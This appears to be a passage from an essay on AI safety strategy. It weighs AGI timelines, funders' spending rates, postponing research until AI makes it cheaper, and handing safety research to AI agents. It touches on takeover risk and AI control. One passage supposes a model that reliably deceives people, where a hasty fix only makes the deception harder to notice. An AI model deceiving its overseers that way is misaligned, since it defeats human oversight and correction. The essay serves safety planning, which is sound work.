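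It advises funders to focus on dates closer to 2035. Tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in two years, because somebody has to start the organisations and train the staff. A funder with more time can build up gradually. Slower AI development might also allow a period in which AI systems can do research as well as people can but remain under control. The funder could then pay for as many AI researchers as needed, without recruiting or training anyone.

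People who want to improve a future without takeover should focus on still later arrival dates, such as 2045. Forethought expects takeover to be less likely then, so this work would be wasted less often. But it is unsure whether a given effort would achieve as much, because people concerned about AI safety now have close ties to the leading companies and would probably have much less influence over a government or Chinese project.

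These thresholds leave out how likely each date is. Suppose a researcher could cut takeover risk by two points if the date is 2027 and by one point if it is 2035. Using the first researcher's estimates, the early date has about 1.5 times (2/1.3) the leverage of the later one. The researcher should still prefer the later date if it is more than about 1.5 times as likely.

The figures are weak evidence for anything more precise than this. The two researchers describe several of them as guesses, and Forethought says the estimates could easily have put the early date first if made on a different day. The analysis is also dated. Forethought wrote that preventing takeover has the highest leverage when AI is two to ten years away, with direct work best at the near end of that range. The end of 2027 has since gone from almost two years away to about one, and much of the direct work that would have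 produced results by 2027 had to start in early 2026.

### Preparing for the early date first

Another argument for giving early dates more attention than their probability suggests is that even someone who thinks AI will probably turn out fine may expect most of the danger to come from an early arrival. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving early, with a 35% risk of takeover, and an 80% chance of arriving late, with a 4% risk. The total risk is 7% + 3.2% = 10.2%, and more than two-thirds of it comes from the early scenario. These figures are invented, but the pattern holds for anyone who thinks takeover is unlikely unless people are caught unprepared.

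This argument works only if people can do something about the early risk. Somebody who thinks takeover is almost certain if AI arrives next year might do better to prepare for a later date, when there would be a real chance of success. The disagreement is about how the returns change as more work is done. In Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic model, the first bit of work is always the most valuable, so a neglected scenario is a good target. But if safety needs a minimum amount of work before it has any chance, a neglected scenario may be hopeless.

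Another argument for preparing for early arrival first is that it's easier to switch to later dates than to earlier ones. A team that prepares for AI arriving in 2028 can prepare for later dates if it hasn't arrived by then, but a team that prepares for 2040 can't recover the lost time if AI arrives in 2028. It therefore seems sensible to do the urgent work now and the rest later if there is still time.

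The rule is right for work that loses nothing by waiting. But building an institution or negotiating a treaty may take ten years, no matter how many people join near the end. People who follow the rule every year will never start a ten-year project. If AI arrived in 2038, they would have finished a dozen one-year projects but built no institution.

### How fast a funder should spend

A funder has to decide how much money to spend now and how much to keep, but doesn't have to choose a single date. In the main model by Cook and Corlouer, one funder controls all the money for reducing risks from AGI. The funder can save the money and earn interest, or spend it on research or on influence over the companies and governments that develop AI. Research and influence both have diminishing returns and lose value over time, and influence also gets more expensive as other people compete for it.

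Research and influence combine into a single measure of preparedness, and each can partly make up for a lack of the other. The chance that AGI goes well then follows an S-shaped curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−l × (preparedness − S₀)))

Here S₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance of success, and l sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. A little more preparation barely helps at the bottom of the curve, helps a lot in the middle, and adds little at the top, where success is already likely. The model multiplies the chance of success on each date by the probability that AGI arrives then, discounts the result by 2% a year for other catastrophes, and adds up the results for all dates. A computer then searches for the spending schedule with the highest total.

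The table gives the best average spending rates for 2022 to 2030, as a share of capital per year. The problem counts as easy if AGI arriving in 2022 would have had a 25% chance of going well, medium if the chance was 10%, and hard if it was 4%.

| Difficulty | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | about 25% | about 18% | about 15% |
| Medium | about 30% | about 12% | about 10% |
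| Hard | about 35% | about 8% | about 5% |

A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is near and slower spending if it is far off, probably because of the S-shaped curve. A funder at the bottom of the curve who has decades can let the money grow until there is enough to reach the steep part, but one who has eight years can't wait that long.

Even some of the high spending rates wouldn't shrink the funder's capital at first. Cook assumed that the capital would initially grow by 20% a year, so a funder spending 12% would still see it grow. At 35%, it would shrink from the start.

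The choice of spending rate also matters more when AGI is near. For a problem of medium difficulty and a median AGI date of 2030, the best schedule raised the total chance of success by 39% in relative terms, compared with spending a steady 4% a year. With a median of 2050, the gain was 12% for a medium problem and under 2% for a hard one.

The columns need shifting for a reader in 2026, because a median of 2030 was eight years away when Cook and Corlouer wrote, and a median of 2040 was 18 years away. Ord's median of 2038 is now about 12 years away. That is between those two intervals, which suggests a rate between 12% and 30% for a medium problem. A funder who agrees with the AI Futures Project expects to have less time than in any of the columns.

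Cook and Corlouer also tested the effect of a late warning, after which the funder knows exactly when AGI will arrive and can spend quickly. Spending 10% of the money in a final six months raised the chance of success by 36%, compared with having no warning. Spending 20% in a final year raised it by 56%. A funder who could count on a warning did best by spending more beforehand, though Cook and Corlouer had perhaps expected such a funder to save more for it. One likely reason is that they assumed earlier research would make last-minute research cheaper.

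Real warnings are less clear than the one in the model, which is never false. The METR report persuaded the AI Futures Project that automated AI research would arrive in 2027, but Mowshowitz found many sceptics a week later. A funder who emptied the account in response to a false alarm would have less money for the real one, and the reported gains don't include that cost.

Some of the model's other simplifications matter more. Cook and Corlouer think its biggest weakness is that it leaves out research paid for by anyone other than the funder it models, especially if AGI is far away. The model also assumes that the funder can't delay AGI and that more capable AI doesn't speed up safety research. It has money growing smoothly, but Cook and Corlouer's estimate of the funds available in October 2022 relied partly on the $17 billion fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX went bankrupt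 the following month.

Cook later ran a version with uncertainty about nearly all the inputs. The best constant spending rate was 4–6% a year, or, if the rate could change once, about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. The run used few samples, but its results are probably a better guide for an unsure funder than the 35% in the corner of the table. These rates are still higher than the rates at which funders were spending at the time.

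### Planning for a broad range of dates

In March 2026 Ord argued against picking a date. People who know the subject well disagree about when transformative AI will arrive, and they draw on different fields and evidence. Anyone with a narrow forecast has to assume that nearly all the others are wrong. Most forecasters are very unsure, so Ord thinks averaging the distributions of a few who disagree would be a reasonable start. Ord's own 80% range runs from three years to a hundred.

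A broad forecast doesn't let people assume whichever date suits them. Ord compares this mistake to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord added that the town needs an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts within a year, leaving no time to build defences, and that it should also start on earthworks to divert the lava in case the eruption is ten years off.

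The later date calls for different work partly because the world will have changed. By 2035 there will have been two more US presidential elections, and a crash might have wiped out today's leading AI companies. Ord suggests that by then export controls might have helped China get ahead in chips by giving it 13 years and a strong reason to build its own industry. High unemployment could make strict regulation of AI popular. Ord therefore puts less value on plans that depend on who runs today's companies and governments, and more on ideas that seem politically impossible now.

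Ord's main example of slow work is a book. It takes about five years to plan a book, find a publisher, write it, wait for publication and wait for readers to act on it. After *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk, Ord thought there wasn't time for another. But if the risk of coming too late reduces a book's expected value by only a fifth, the book is worth writing if its value before that reduction is at least 1/0.8 = 1.25 times that of the best immediate alternative.

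This leaves out that, in Cotton-Barratt's model, direct work is worth more in a neglected field. Ord accepts that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, and that this can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. But a book that brings people into the field is closer to Cotton-Barratt's growth model, where an extra contribution doesn't lose value as the field grows. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will remain their best option about half the time after they account for AI timelines.

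Later forecasts make a loss of one fifth look optimistic. In April the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward because AI agents had improved at coding faster than it expected. In July Ord told Wiblin that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its value. In November Lifland and colleagues put the chance for 2027 at 35–65%. If that applied to Ord's event, a book begun in December 2026 would keep at most 35–65% of its value, and less once the risk from 2028 to 2031 was included. Ord expects a lag between very intelligent AI and a transformed world, so the forecast doesn't quite apply, but the lag could be short.

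Past forecasts give some reason to move towards the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. These results are a reason to give less weight to the slowest forecasts, but they cover a short period and are little evidence of whether the last steps to transformative AI will be harder.

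Opinion has also swung back and forth, too quickly for anyone to finish a five-year plan if they rebuilt it after each swing. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls making a video about why so many experts had moved to later dates. Those experts were already moving back to earlier ones by the time it came out.

Suppose a planner gives equal weight to Ord's one in five and to a forecast with a 75% chance of arrival within five years. The book then keeps (80% + 25%)/2, or about half, of its value, so it has to be about twice as good as the immediate alternative, instead of 1.25 times as good. That rules out many books, but not a project that would otherwise do ten times as much good as the alternative, and Ord thinks some long projects are better than the alternatives by a factor of 10 or even 100. Even someone who accepts only the 75% forecast should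 start a project that would otherwise do more than four times as much good.

People may still avoid such projects because they don't want to look foolish. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt worried that this fear would keep people from preparing for early arrival, since their work would look like a waste of time if AI hadn't arrived after 20 years. Ord now sees it discouraging slow projects, because people imagine how they would feel if AI arrived halfway through. People might regret their decision in either case, but that wouldn't show it was wrong when they made it.

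Ord thinks people should specialise rather than each hedge against every date, as long as somebody covers each plausible period. A researcher in the middle of a useful one-year experiment should finish it, and someone with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years shouldn't give it up because AI might come first. Ord also thinks governments do far too little about early arrival, while people who already work on AI safety may be betting on it too heavily. Ord isn't sure about the second claim, because it is hard to see everything they are working on. By Cotton-Barratt's median estimates, they would be betting too heavily on early arrival only if the late scenario were set to get less than about three times as much work as the early one.

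## Postponing research until AI makes it cheaper

A project that would take years today might take months once AI systems can do most of the work. That is a reason for researchers to postpone it, but AI could become dangerous while they wait.

### The wait calculation

Writers on space travel have studied a similar choice. In "Far Centaurus", a 1944 story by A. E. van Vogt, a crew takes 500 years to reach Alpha Centauri and finds it already inhabited by people who left Earth later in faster ships. *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011) describes this as the "incessant obsolescence postulate", the idea that whenever a probe is launched, a later one with more modern equipment will arrive first.

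Each further year of waiting saves less travel time than the one before, so there comes a point when it is best to launch. In 2006, Andrew Kennedy published what is now called the wait calculation, a method for finding that point. Heller's *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (2017) turned it into a formula for the best launch date.

Suppose a ship that left today would travel for τ years, and ships double in speed every h years. A ship that leaves after t years then arrives after

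total time = t + τ × 2^(−t/h)

The first term is the wait and the second is the journey. Each year of waiting shortens the journey at a rate of ln 2/h times its current length, where ln 2 is about 0.69. Waiting is worthwhile as long as a year's wait takes more than a year off the journey, which is true as long as the journey would take longer than h/ln 2, or about 1.44h. The best wait is therefore

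best wait = h × log₂(τ × ln 2 / h)

Heller found that top speeds had doubled about every 15 years, from an early steam locomotive in 1804 to the Voyager 1 probe in 2015. At that rate, a crew facing a journey that would take 100 years today should wait 33 years and then travel for 22, arriving after 55 years. A crew whose journey would take less than 21.6 years today should leave now.

The same rule applies to research if the time a project needs halves every h years. Waiting then makes sense only while the project would take longer than h/ln 2 years. The table shows a project that would take four years today, with a halving time of one year.

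| Start after | Work takes | Finish after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 4 years | 4 years |
| 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| 1.5 years | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
| 2 years | 1 year | 3 years |
| 3 years | 6 months | 3.5 years |

A researcher finishes soonest by waiting about 1.5 years to start, which means finishing about 2.9 years from now. Starting six months earlier or later than that delays the finish by only about a month. But starting after two years takes half as much work as starting after one, and the research is finished on the same day either way.

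The result depends heavily on the halving time. If it is two years, the best wait for the four-year project is about 11 months, which brings the finish forward by only two months. If it is more than about 2.8 years, the researcher should start at once. Even with a halving time of one year, waiting can't bring forward the finish of a project that would take less than about 17 months today, as many research papers would.

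### Changing tools partway through

Researchers can usually switch to a better AI model in the middle of a project, whereas a starship keeps the engine it left with. If the researcher with the four-year project can use each improvement as soon as it appears, the work goes twice as fast after one year and four times as fast after two. A researcher who starts today then finishes in about 1.9 years, and could not finish sooner by starting later.

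Waiting still saves labour. If the same researcher starts after 1.5 years, the project takes one year of work instead of 1.9. This frees 11 months for other projects, but the project finishes about seven months later.

So the original calculation best suits work that must continue with the tools it started with, such as a long training run, where the chips and methods are hard to change halfway through. Most software projects can change tools more easily, especially if an AI model can rewrite the old code. For those projects, the reason to wait is that the researcher has something better to do in the meantime.

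### When the anchor date falls during the wait

If a project is useless until somebody finishes it, the plan that finishes earliest has the best chance of being in time, whatever the AI timeline. Under the same even mixture of the 20% and 5% timelines, a four-year project that can't change tools has a 61% chance of being in time if it starts today and a 69% chance if it starts in 1.5 years.

On the same mixture, there is an 18% chance that the anchor date falls during the wait, before anyone has done any work. A project started at once wouldn't be finished by then either, but it might have produced useful early results. If a half-finished project is worth half as much as a finished one, starting at once is slightly better, even though the project finishes a year later than it would after waiting. Starting at once secures 78% of the project's value on average, compared with 75% for waiting.

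These figures are calculated as if the halving time and the anchor date were independent, but rapid AI progress shortens the halving time and brings the anchor date forward. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The estimate is uncertain, partly because METR had no controlled experiment. But if AI can halve the length of a safety project in a year, it is probably speeding up capability research too. Anyone who expects a halving time of one year should therefore give more weight to the 20% timeline than to the 5% one.

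Researchers can't save their time for later, so postponing one project means doing another first. Suppose an experiment would take a year if started now but six months if started next year, and a theory paper would take a year either way. On the 20% timeline, if researchers do the experiment first, it has an 80% chance of being finished in time and the paper has a 64% chance. If they do the paper first, the paper has an 80% chance and the experiment has a 72% chance, and they have six months left for other work. Ignoring those six months, they should do the experiment first only if it is at least 1.9 times as valuable as the paper.

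### Postponing engineering

In *you should delay engineering heavy research*, an AI safety researcher made a New Year's resolution for 2025 not to work on any bigger project without a clear reason for doing it now. AI agents could already do some coding tasks that took machine learning researchers up to two hours, while AI had improved more slowly at generating ideas. The researcher therefore thought many projects were better left as written plans until an AI agent could carry them out.

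To test the idea, the researcher went back over five papers from 2024 and asked whether each should have waited.

| Subject of the paper | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing part of a commercial language model | Right time | Researchers should normally disclose a security flaw at once |
| Open problems in making language models safe | Right time | Other researchers use it as a reference |
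| A contest between attackers and defenders of language models | Too early | Most of the work was building the platform, and the models soon went out of date |
| How language models refuse requests | Right time | It led to useful work by others |
| Checking AI forecasts for consistency | Probably too early | It took a lot of engineering, and good AI forecasters didn't exist yet |

The researcher concluded that half of the papers were mistimed, but clearly faulted only two of the five when judging them individually. Those two papers involved a lot of software, and their results would have been more useful with later models. The researcher also thought a quick 15-page version of the 56-page paper on forecasts might have been a better use of time. Writing a short paper is often a good alternative to waiting, because researchers can publish the idea now and leave the more demanding tests for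 later.

Whether a paper should have waited depends on more than how long it took. The researcher contributed about ten pages of mathematics and work on algorithms to the paper on stealing a model, and this might have taken only days with the AI of 2025. Publishing early was still right, because attackers could have found the flaw too. But another group independently did much of the same work and published it a week later, so the early start may have made very little difference. The audit leaves out this kind of duplication, and it is one person's judgement of their own work.

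The post also lists kinds of work that should not wait:

- finding security flaws before attackers can use them
- removing an obstacle that is holding up research on a problem people would work on anyway
- projects that teach the researcher skills that will stay useful
- showing what current AI systems do, when this could affect a technical or policy debate that is already under way
- demonstrating a new line of research so that others take it up

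Projects that aim to influence a debate or attract other researchers need time for their ideas to spread. The post therefore recommends them only to people with a good reputation or a concrete plan for reaching the right audience. Similarly, a good technical method may never be used in the most advanced models if its inventor has no influence over the companies that train them.

Learning by doing is the hardest of these to weigh. The researcher had become much better at research over the year and doubted this would have happened without hands-on work. This is Ord's self-improvement factor again, and it loses value as AI takes over the skills being learned. Learning to set up a test platform by hand may be of little use by 2028, but learning to tell a sound experiment from a misleading one will probably still be useful.

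For everything else, the post proposes a test that assumes coding time halves every year. Anyone planning a large technical project would first write down what it is for and why somebody should do it this year rather than in two years, when it would take a quarter of the engineering time.

Cutting engineering time to a quarter would shorten the whole project by a smaller proportion, because research also involves other work. Suppose a project takes a year, with eight months of engineering and four months of choosing the question, interpreting results and writing. In two years, the engineering would take two months, but the whole project would still take six. If the other work never gets faster, the project will always take at least four months, however long researchers wait.

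One commenter asked whether the post was really an argument for speeding up AI. Work on propulsion is always timely for people who want to reach another star, and work on better AI is likewise always timely for people who want AI to do their research. But safety researchers don't need to build the tools they are waiting for, because AI companies will build them anyway. Helping would also bring the anchor date closer.

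Another commenter read the post as advice to prepare for a sprint just before AI becomes too strong to control, when researchers would have the best tools and the most relevant systems to study. The commenter worried that people might miss the right moment without noticing. This danger is serious. Between August and November 2026, the AI Futures Project brought its forecast for automated AI research forward by about a year, so a group that had planned to start its sprint in 2028 would have had to start in 2027.

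### Which tasks are getting cheaper

AI agents have improved a great deal since that resolution, but unevenly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) measures how much coding agents are speeding up the company's own research and where they remain weak. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that in October agents completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

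Agents' success also depends on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. So "engineering" is too broad a category for deciding what to postpone. A safety team can already delegate most of the work of monitoring hundreds of small training runs, but may still have to write much of a complicated model-serving system by hand.

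The rise since March isn't a reliable basis for estimating a halving time. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so part of the improvement could come from better delegation. A higher success rate also doesn't translate directly into time saved. An agent that succeeds half the time can save several hours or waste them, depending on how quickly somebody can tell whether it succeeded.

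METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the problem of changing tasks by giving everyone the same one. METR randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the stronger Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up, or a little less than one halving of the time needed. But this was a small trial of the method, and the task had a numerical score to improve, which much of safety research lacks.

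OpenAI's researchers still do most of the planning. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), an earlier OpenAI report from September, found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote. Over the previous six months, a person also had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. It notes that computing power also limits progress.

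According to The Rundown AI, researchers interviewed for the November report complained about agents' research judgement and "AI slop". They attributed a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's models, to people, but said that the company's coding agent had helped to produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas. Anyone who postpones only the engineering because they expect people to keep producing the ideas may find that AI makes it easier to come up with ideas too.

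People also have to check what the agents produce. OpenAI released three AI-written mathematics manuscripts and withdrew them the next day because of a sign error. Checking safety research could take a lot of effort, because a mistaken result might persuade a company that a dangerous model is safe. Postponing a project therefore makes more sense if people can check the result much faster than they could produce it.

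Using AI to save researchers' time does not always save money. OpenAI valued the median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day at list prices, which would come to about $600,000 over 250 working days. For a small safety organisation, that could cost more than hiring another person. Prices for the same capability may fall, but an organisation that plans to do its engineering with the best agents of 2028 should save money for them while it waits.

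### Leaving strategy questions for later

Some researchers want to postpone much of AI strategy as well, meaning research on which decisions people should make about AI and in what order. They call their approach "just-in-time". It has four steps:

1. There are more open questions about AI strategy than people can answer now.
2. At some point, help from AI and greater public attention will make far more strategy research possible.
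3. Work done today on a question that people will need to answer only after that point could then be worth orders of magnitude less, because so much other work will go into the question before anybody needs the answer.
4. Researchers should therefore give priority to questions that people must answer before then, and to work that brings the AI help sooner or makes it better.

They suggest a threshold of a hundredfold increase in the capacity for strategy research. The early period, as they call it, ends a month or two after that, so that the extra research has time to produce results. Their rough guess is that this will happen in about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15 years.

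Whether more research makes extra work much less valuable depends on how quickly returns diminish. In Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic model, if the total amount of work is a hundred times larger, a little extra work is worth a hundredth as much. Waiting also reduces nearsightedness, the difficulty of foreseeing which work will be useful.

The argument assumes that AI develops fairly continuously, so that small changes come before large ones and AI can help with strategy before the hardest decisions arrive. If AI able to take control appeared first, people would face those decisions without that help. Proponents accept that superintelligence might arrive before AI can help in this way if AI improves very suddenly.

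They sort the early questions into five groups. The first is about the early period itself, including which abilities AI will gain first and which institutions it will weaken. The second is about preparing for dangers that could come before superintelligence, such as AI that seeks power or helps someone make a biological weapon. The third is about looking far enough ahead to know which early choices will be hard to reverse. The fourth is about what people can influence, such as which kinds of work AI automates first. The fifth is about developing better basic concepts, such as when to treat a collection of AI systems as one agent.

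The reason to work on basic concepts first is that AI might become good at research within an existing set of concepts before it becomes good at inventing new ones. Human work on the concepts is slow and rarely changes a decision directly, but in that case it would make a large amount of later AI research more useful.

The proponents think researchers should by default postpone questions about the later period, unless there is a particular reason to act early. The same subject often contains both kinds of question.

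| Subject | Postpone | Study now |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Legal systems for living alongside superintelligent AI | Rules for managing weaker AI |
| Alignment | Aligning a superintelligence that appears in a world much like today's | Making early systems safe enough to trust with harder problems |
| Coups | Defences against coups that only much stronger AI could make possible | Coups that could happen soon |
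| Space | How to divide up galaxies | Concepts that would help people think about it later |
| Deals with AI | Exactly which goals would lead a misaligned AI to accept a deal | Whether AI will be able to make deals before people want to make them |
| AI welfare | Exactly how companies should respond to what models report about themselves | Which early decisions could be hard to reverse |

Even for a question in the middle column, they recommend a first attempt that takes little effort, in case they are wrong about how long the question can wait.

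The row on alignment is the most disputable. Aligning superintelligence may take so many steps that have to be done in order that a hundred times as many researchers wouldn't finish it much sooner. If Christiano is right that the risk of takeover is high within three years, alignment could also become urgent before AI can help with the research.

### What if the AI help doesn't come in time?

A critic accepted that the argument would work if people could be sure that a hundred times as much research would be done later, but doubted that they could. The extra research might happen inside an AI company that has no interest in the question. AI might be much better at engineering than at philosophy, or outsiders might not have access to the best systems. People might also need the answer earlier than expected, because new ideas take time to gain acceptance.

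Suppose there is a chance p that a hundred times as much work will be done later, and otherwise there will be no extra work. If the value of working on the question now would be 1 without any later help, its expected value is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × 1/100

At p = 50%, this is 0.505, so the chance of later help roughly halves the value of working now. At p = 90%, it is 0.109, so the value falls to about a tenth. The critic thought it was hard to be more than 90% confident that the help would come in time.

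A factor of two is often too small to change what someone should work on, because the best project on a late question can easily be more than twice as good as the best one on an early question. A factor of ten matters more but still doesn't rule out every late question. The critic therefore wanted people to weigh timing alongside other considerations rather than use it as a filter.

The same reasoning applies to how much work the whole field should do. With logarithmic returns, a question with a 50% chance of later help should get half as much work as an equally important question that can't wait, and one with a 90% chance should get a tenth as much. Both amounts are considerably more than a quick first attempt. The critic acknowledged that assuming either overwhelming help or none was a simplification.

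The proponents agreed with the arithmetic but questioned how to apply it. Work done now on a late question matters mainly if the AI help doesn't come, so people should ask how much good they could do in that situation. If they could do three times as much good there as the simple calculation assumes, even a 90% chance of help would reduce the value of working now only to about 0.31. If that situation would be nearly hopeless, the value could be far below 0.1. The proponents weren't sure which was more likely. They added that people could also work on making the help arrive in time, which might be better than preparing to do without it.

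They were also more willing to be over 90% confident. They suggested that people living before the industrial revolution could reasonably have predicted that humanity would get much better at thinking about space strategy before anyone reached the moon. The critic still thought such confidence would be justified for only a few questions.

OpenAI's agents do a great deal of coding and very little planning, which gives some support to the critic's worry about uneven abilities. This is weaker evidence about what AI will be able to do in five years. The proponents' confidence seems reasonable for dividing up galaxies, which nobody is likely to do before AI can give good advice. It seems much too high for a question that people must settle when AI research becomes automated, because the help they need might arrive in the same few months as the decision.

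Another objection is that strategy research is unusually easy to postpone because it consists almost entirely of thinking. Some other kinds of preparation take a minimum amount of time, however fast the research is. Systems for detecting new pathogens need equipment, and a coalition needs people to trust one another. Suppose a network for detecting pathogens needs one year of research and three years of construction, negotiation and training. If people wait two years for an AI that can do the research in a week, the network will be ready after about five years instead of four.

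## Preparing safety research for AI systems to take over

If AI systems are going to do most safety research, people need to finish only the research that the AI systems' work will depend on. They may only need to start other research threads, so that AI systems can continue them.

Vladimir Nesov argued in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) that even theory decades from practical use is worth starting. Nesov's main example is agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goals and rational agents are. People who expect AI soon tend to prefer interpretability or AI control (limiting the harm a misaligned AI can do), which could be useful within a few years. But once AI systems can do research, somebody has to choose what they work on. People can direct an AI towards a line of research only as well as they understand it, and even a very incomplete agenda would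 help them do so without relying as much on the AI's own judgement.

That judgement is still poor. In the two case studies of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents handled the engineering without help but struggled to find a new approach when experiments contradicted their first hypotheses. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a test in which twelve leading models assessed 1,099 research proposals and generally overestimated how sound the proposals were.

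Unlike Ord's case for writing a book, Nesov's argument doesn't depend on AI possibly arriving late, because it leaves the slow part to the AI. But early work on a theory saves very little time. Suppose a theory needs 20 years of sequential human work, AI researchers arrive in two years, and AI able to take control arrives a year after that. If people leave the whole theory to the AI researchers, the AI will have to work 20 times as fast as people to finish in time. If people do the first two years of it, the AI will still have to work 18 times as fast. Adding more AI researchers wouldn't help much, as *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* points out, because so much of the work on a theory has to be done in sequence. So the benefit of starting early has to come almost entirely from pointing the AI in a better direction.

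### What a half-finished agenda is worth

A reader, Charbel-Raphaël, replied to Nesov that a half-finished paper on decision theory is probably better than nothing, but that short timelines still make such work about ten times less useful. It also takes time away from studying current models and working on regulation.

Charbel-Raphaël didn't derive the factor of ten, but mildly pessimistic guesses are enough to produce it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the agenda points in a useful direction, a 40% chance that somebody sets AI to work on it, and a 50% chance that people can tell whether the result is right. If these are independent, the chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10%. Theory is then still the best choice for someone whose agenda, if completed, would do more than ten times as much good as anything else they could work on, but few agendas are likely to be that valuable.

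Charbel-Raphaël also suspected motivated reasoning, since the argument gives theorists a reason to carry on with what they were already doing. That is a good reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. Another reader, Davidmanheim, agreed with Nesov and added that superintelligence could be a long way off even if an early form of AGI arrives soon. In that case, people might have time to finish some of the theory themselves.

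Giving AI systems a mistaken research agenda could be worse than giving them none. Charbel-Raphaël doubted that today's agent foundations research is heading in the right direction, and worried that passing it on to AI systems that do research would entrench bad ideas. It might be better to give them less guidance but of higher quality, perhaps about research methods or how to verify results.

### Who will supply the computing power

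Another reader of *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argued that the leaders of AI companies would decide what their AI researchers work on, so an agenda those leaders don't respect will probably never get any computing power. The reader suggested that people with an unusual theory should put much of their effort into making it credible, and should also build good relations with the companies, which may want human experts to supervise large numbers of agents.

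Someone else thought company leaders would hardly matter, because no company stays ahead for long and at least five had plenty of computing power. If even one of them sells access to its models, outsiders can put a strong AI to work on whatever they like. On this view, researchers should concentrate on learning to use AI well.

Others replied that companies might keep most of their chips for their own research once it was automated. Companies might also stop selling their best models because of the danger of cyberattacks, or sell them only to large, vetted customers. If progress had sped up enough by then, a model 90 days behind the best might be as far behind as GPT-2 was behind GPT-4.

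Outsiders can do a lot with the models on sale today, but Nesov's plan needs them to have access when AI first becomes able to develop a theory, and that may be when companies have the most reason to restrict it. If the best line of research is too obscure for the companies, *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* suggests looking for a compromise, a closely related line that is easier to explain to them.

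### What can't wait for the endgame

Steven Byrnes's *“Endgame Safety” for AGI* (2023) discusses safety work that people do at the last moment, just before or even after somebody starts running AI that could get irreversibly out of control. Some work has to wait until then, because nobody can look for bugs in a system's code or write unit tests for it before the code exists. Byrnes also expects people to learn some more important things about AGI only while building it.

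Byrnes rejects two conclusions that people draw from this. One is that they should bring the endgame forward to start work on it sooner. Byrnes compares this to having every safety researcher hibernate for the years it would skip. If they didn't rush the endgame, researchers could work during those years and still do the endgame work afterwards.

One commenter gave a better reason to hurry. If AI research became automated while only three companies had the strongest models, and one of them cared mainly about safety, perhaps a third of the automated research would be on safety. Two years later, with five more companies competing, the share might be an eighth. The argument holds only if AI can already do useful safety research and is safe enough to trust with it. The benefit of the larger share must also outweigh whatever people would have achieved in those two years.

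The other conclusion is that people should save their resources for the endgame, when researchers will know much more. This takes the nearsightedness argument to an extreme. Byrnes agrees that researchers will know more then, but expects them to be very short of time, because somebody less careful may be about to deploy a similar system. Several kinds of work also take years, no matter how many people join at the end.

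| Work that people wrongly put off | Why it takes years |
|---|---|
| Working out basic concepts | Each insight depends on earlier ones |
| Persuading other people | Evidence and good explanations take time, and some opponents never change their minds |
| Building complex tools | People have to design, test and repair them |
| Training researchers | Few people already have the right knowledge |

Researchers who find a problem late may not be able to fix it. They might have a model that reliably deceives people and still not know how to stop the deception. A hasty fix might only make it harder to notice. If the solution were to start again with a different kind of AI, they would not have time.

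Byrnes was thinking of human researchers. AI researchers might do better because they could take each step faster. Speed would help a great deal with building tools and perhaps with developing concepts. It would help less with persuasion, since the people who need persuading would still think at the same speed. AI also can't go back and collect data that nobody recorded. One of Nesov's readers made this point about research on ageing, which depends on following people for decades.

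### Two experiments with AI researchers

In 2026, two experiments tested how much safety research AI agents could already do. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the first, in which nine copies of the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. People may one day face a similar problem in training AI that is smarter than they are. A method scored 0 if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it did as well as it would have if trained on the correct answers.

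Two human researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents then spent five days proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings, and reached 0.97. This cost about $18,000, so a small organisation could afford to try the same thing. The result doesn't show that a single agent is a better researcher than a person, because the agents worked 800 hours between them, far more than two people can work in a week.

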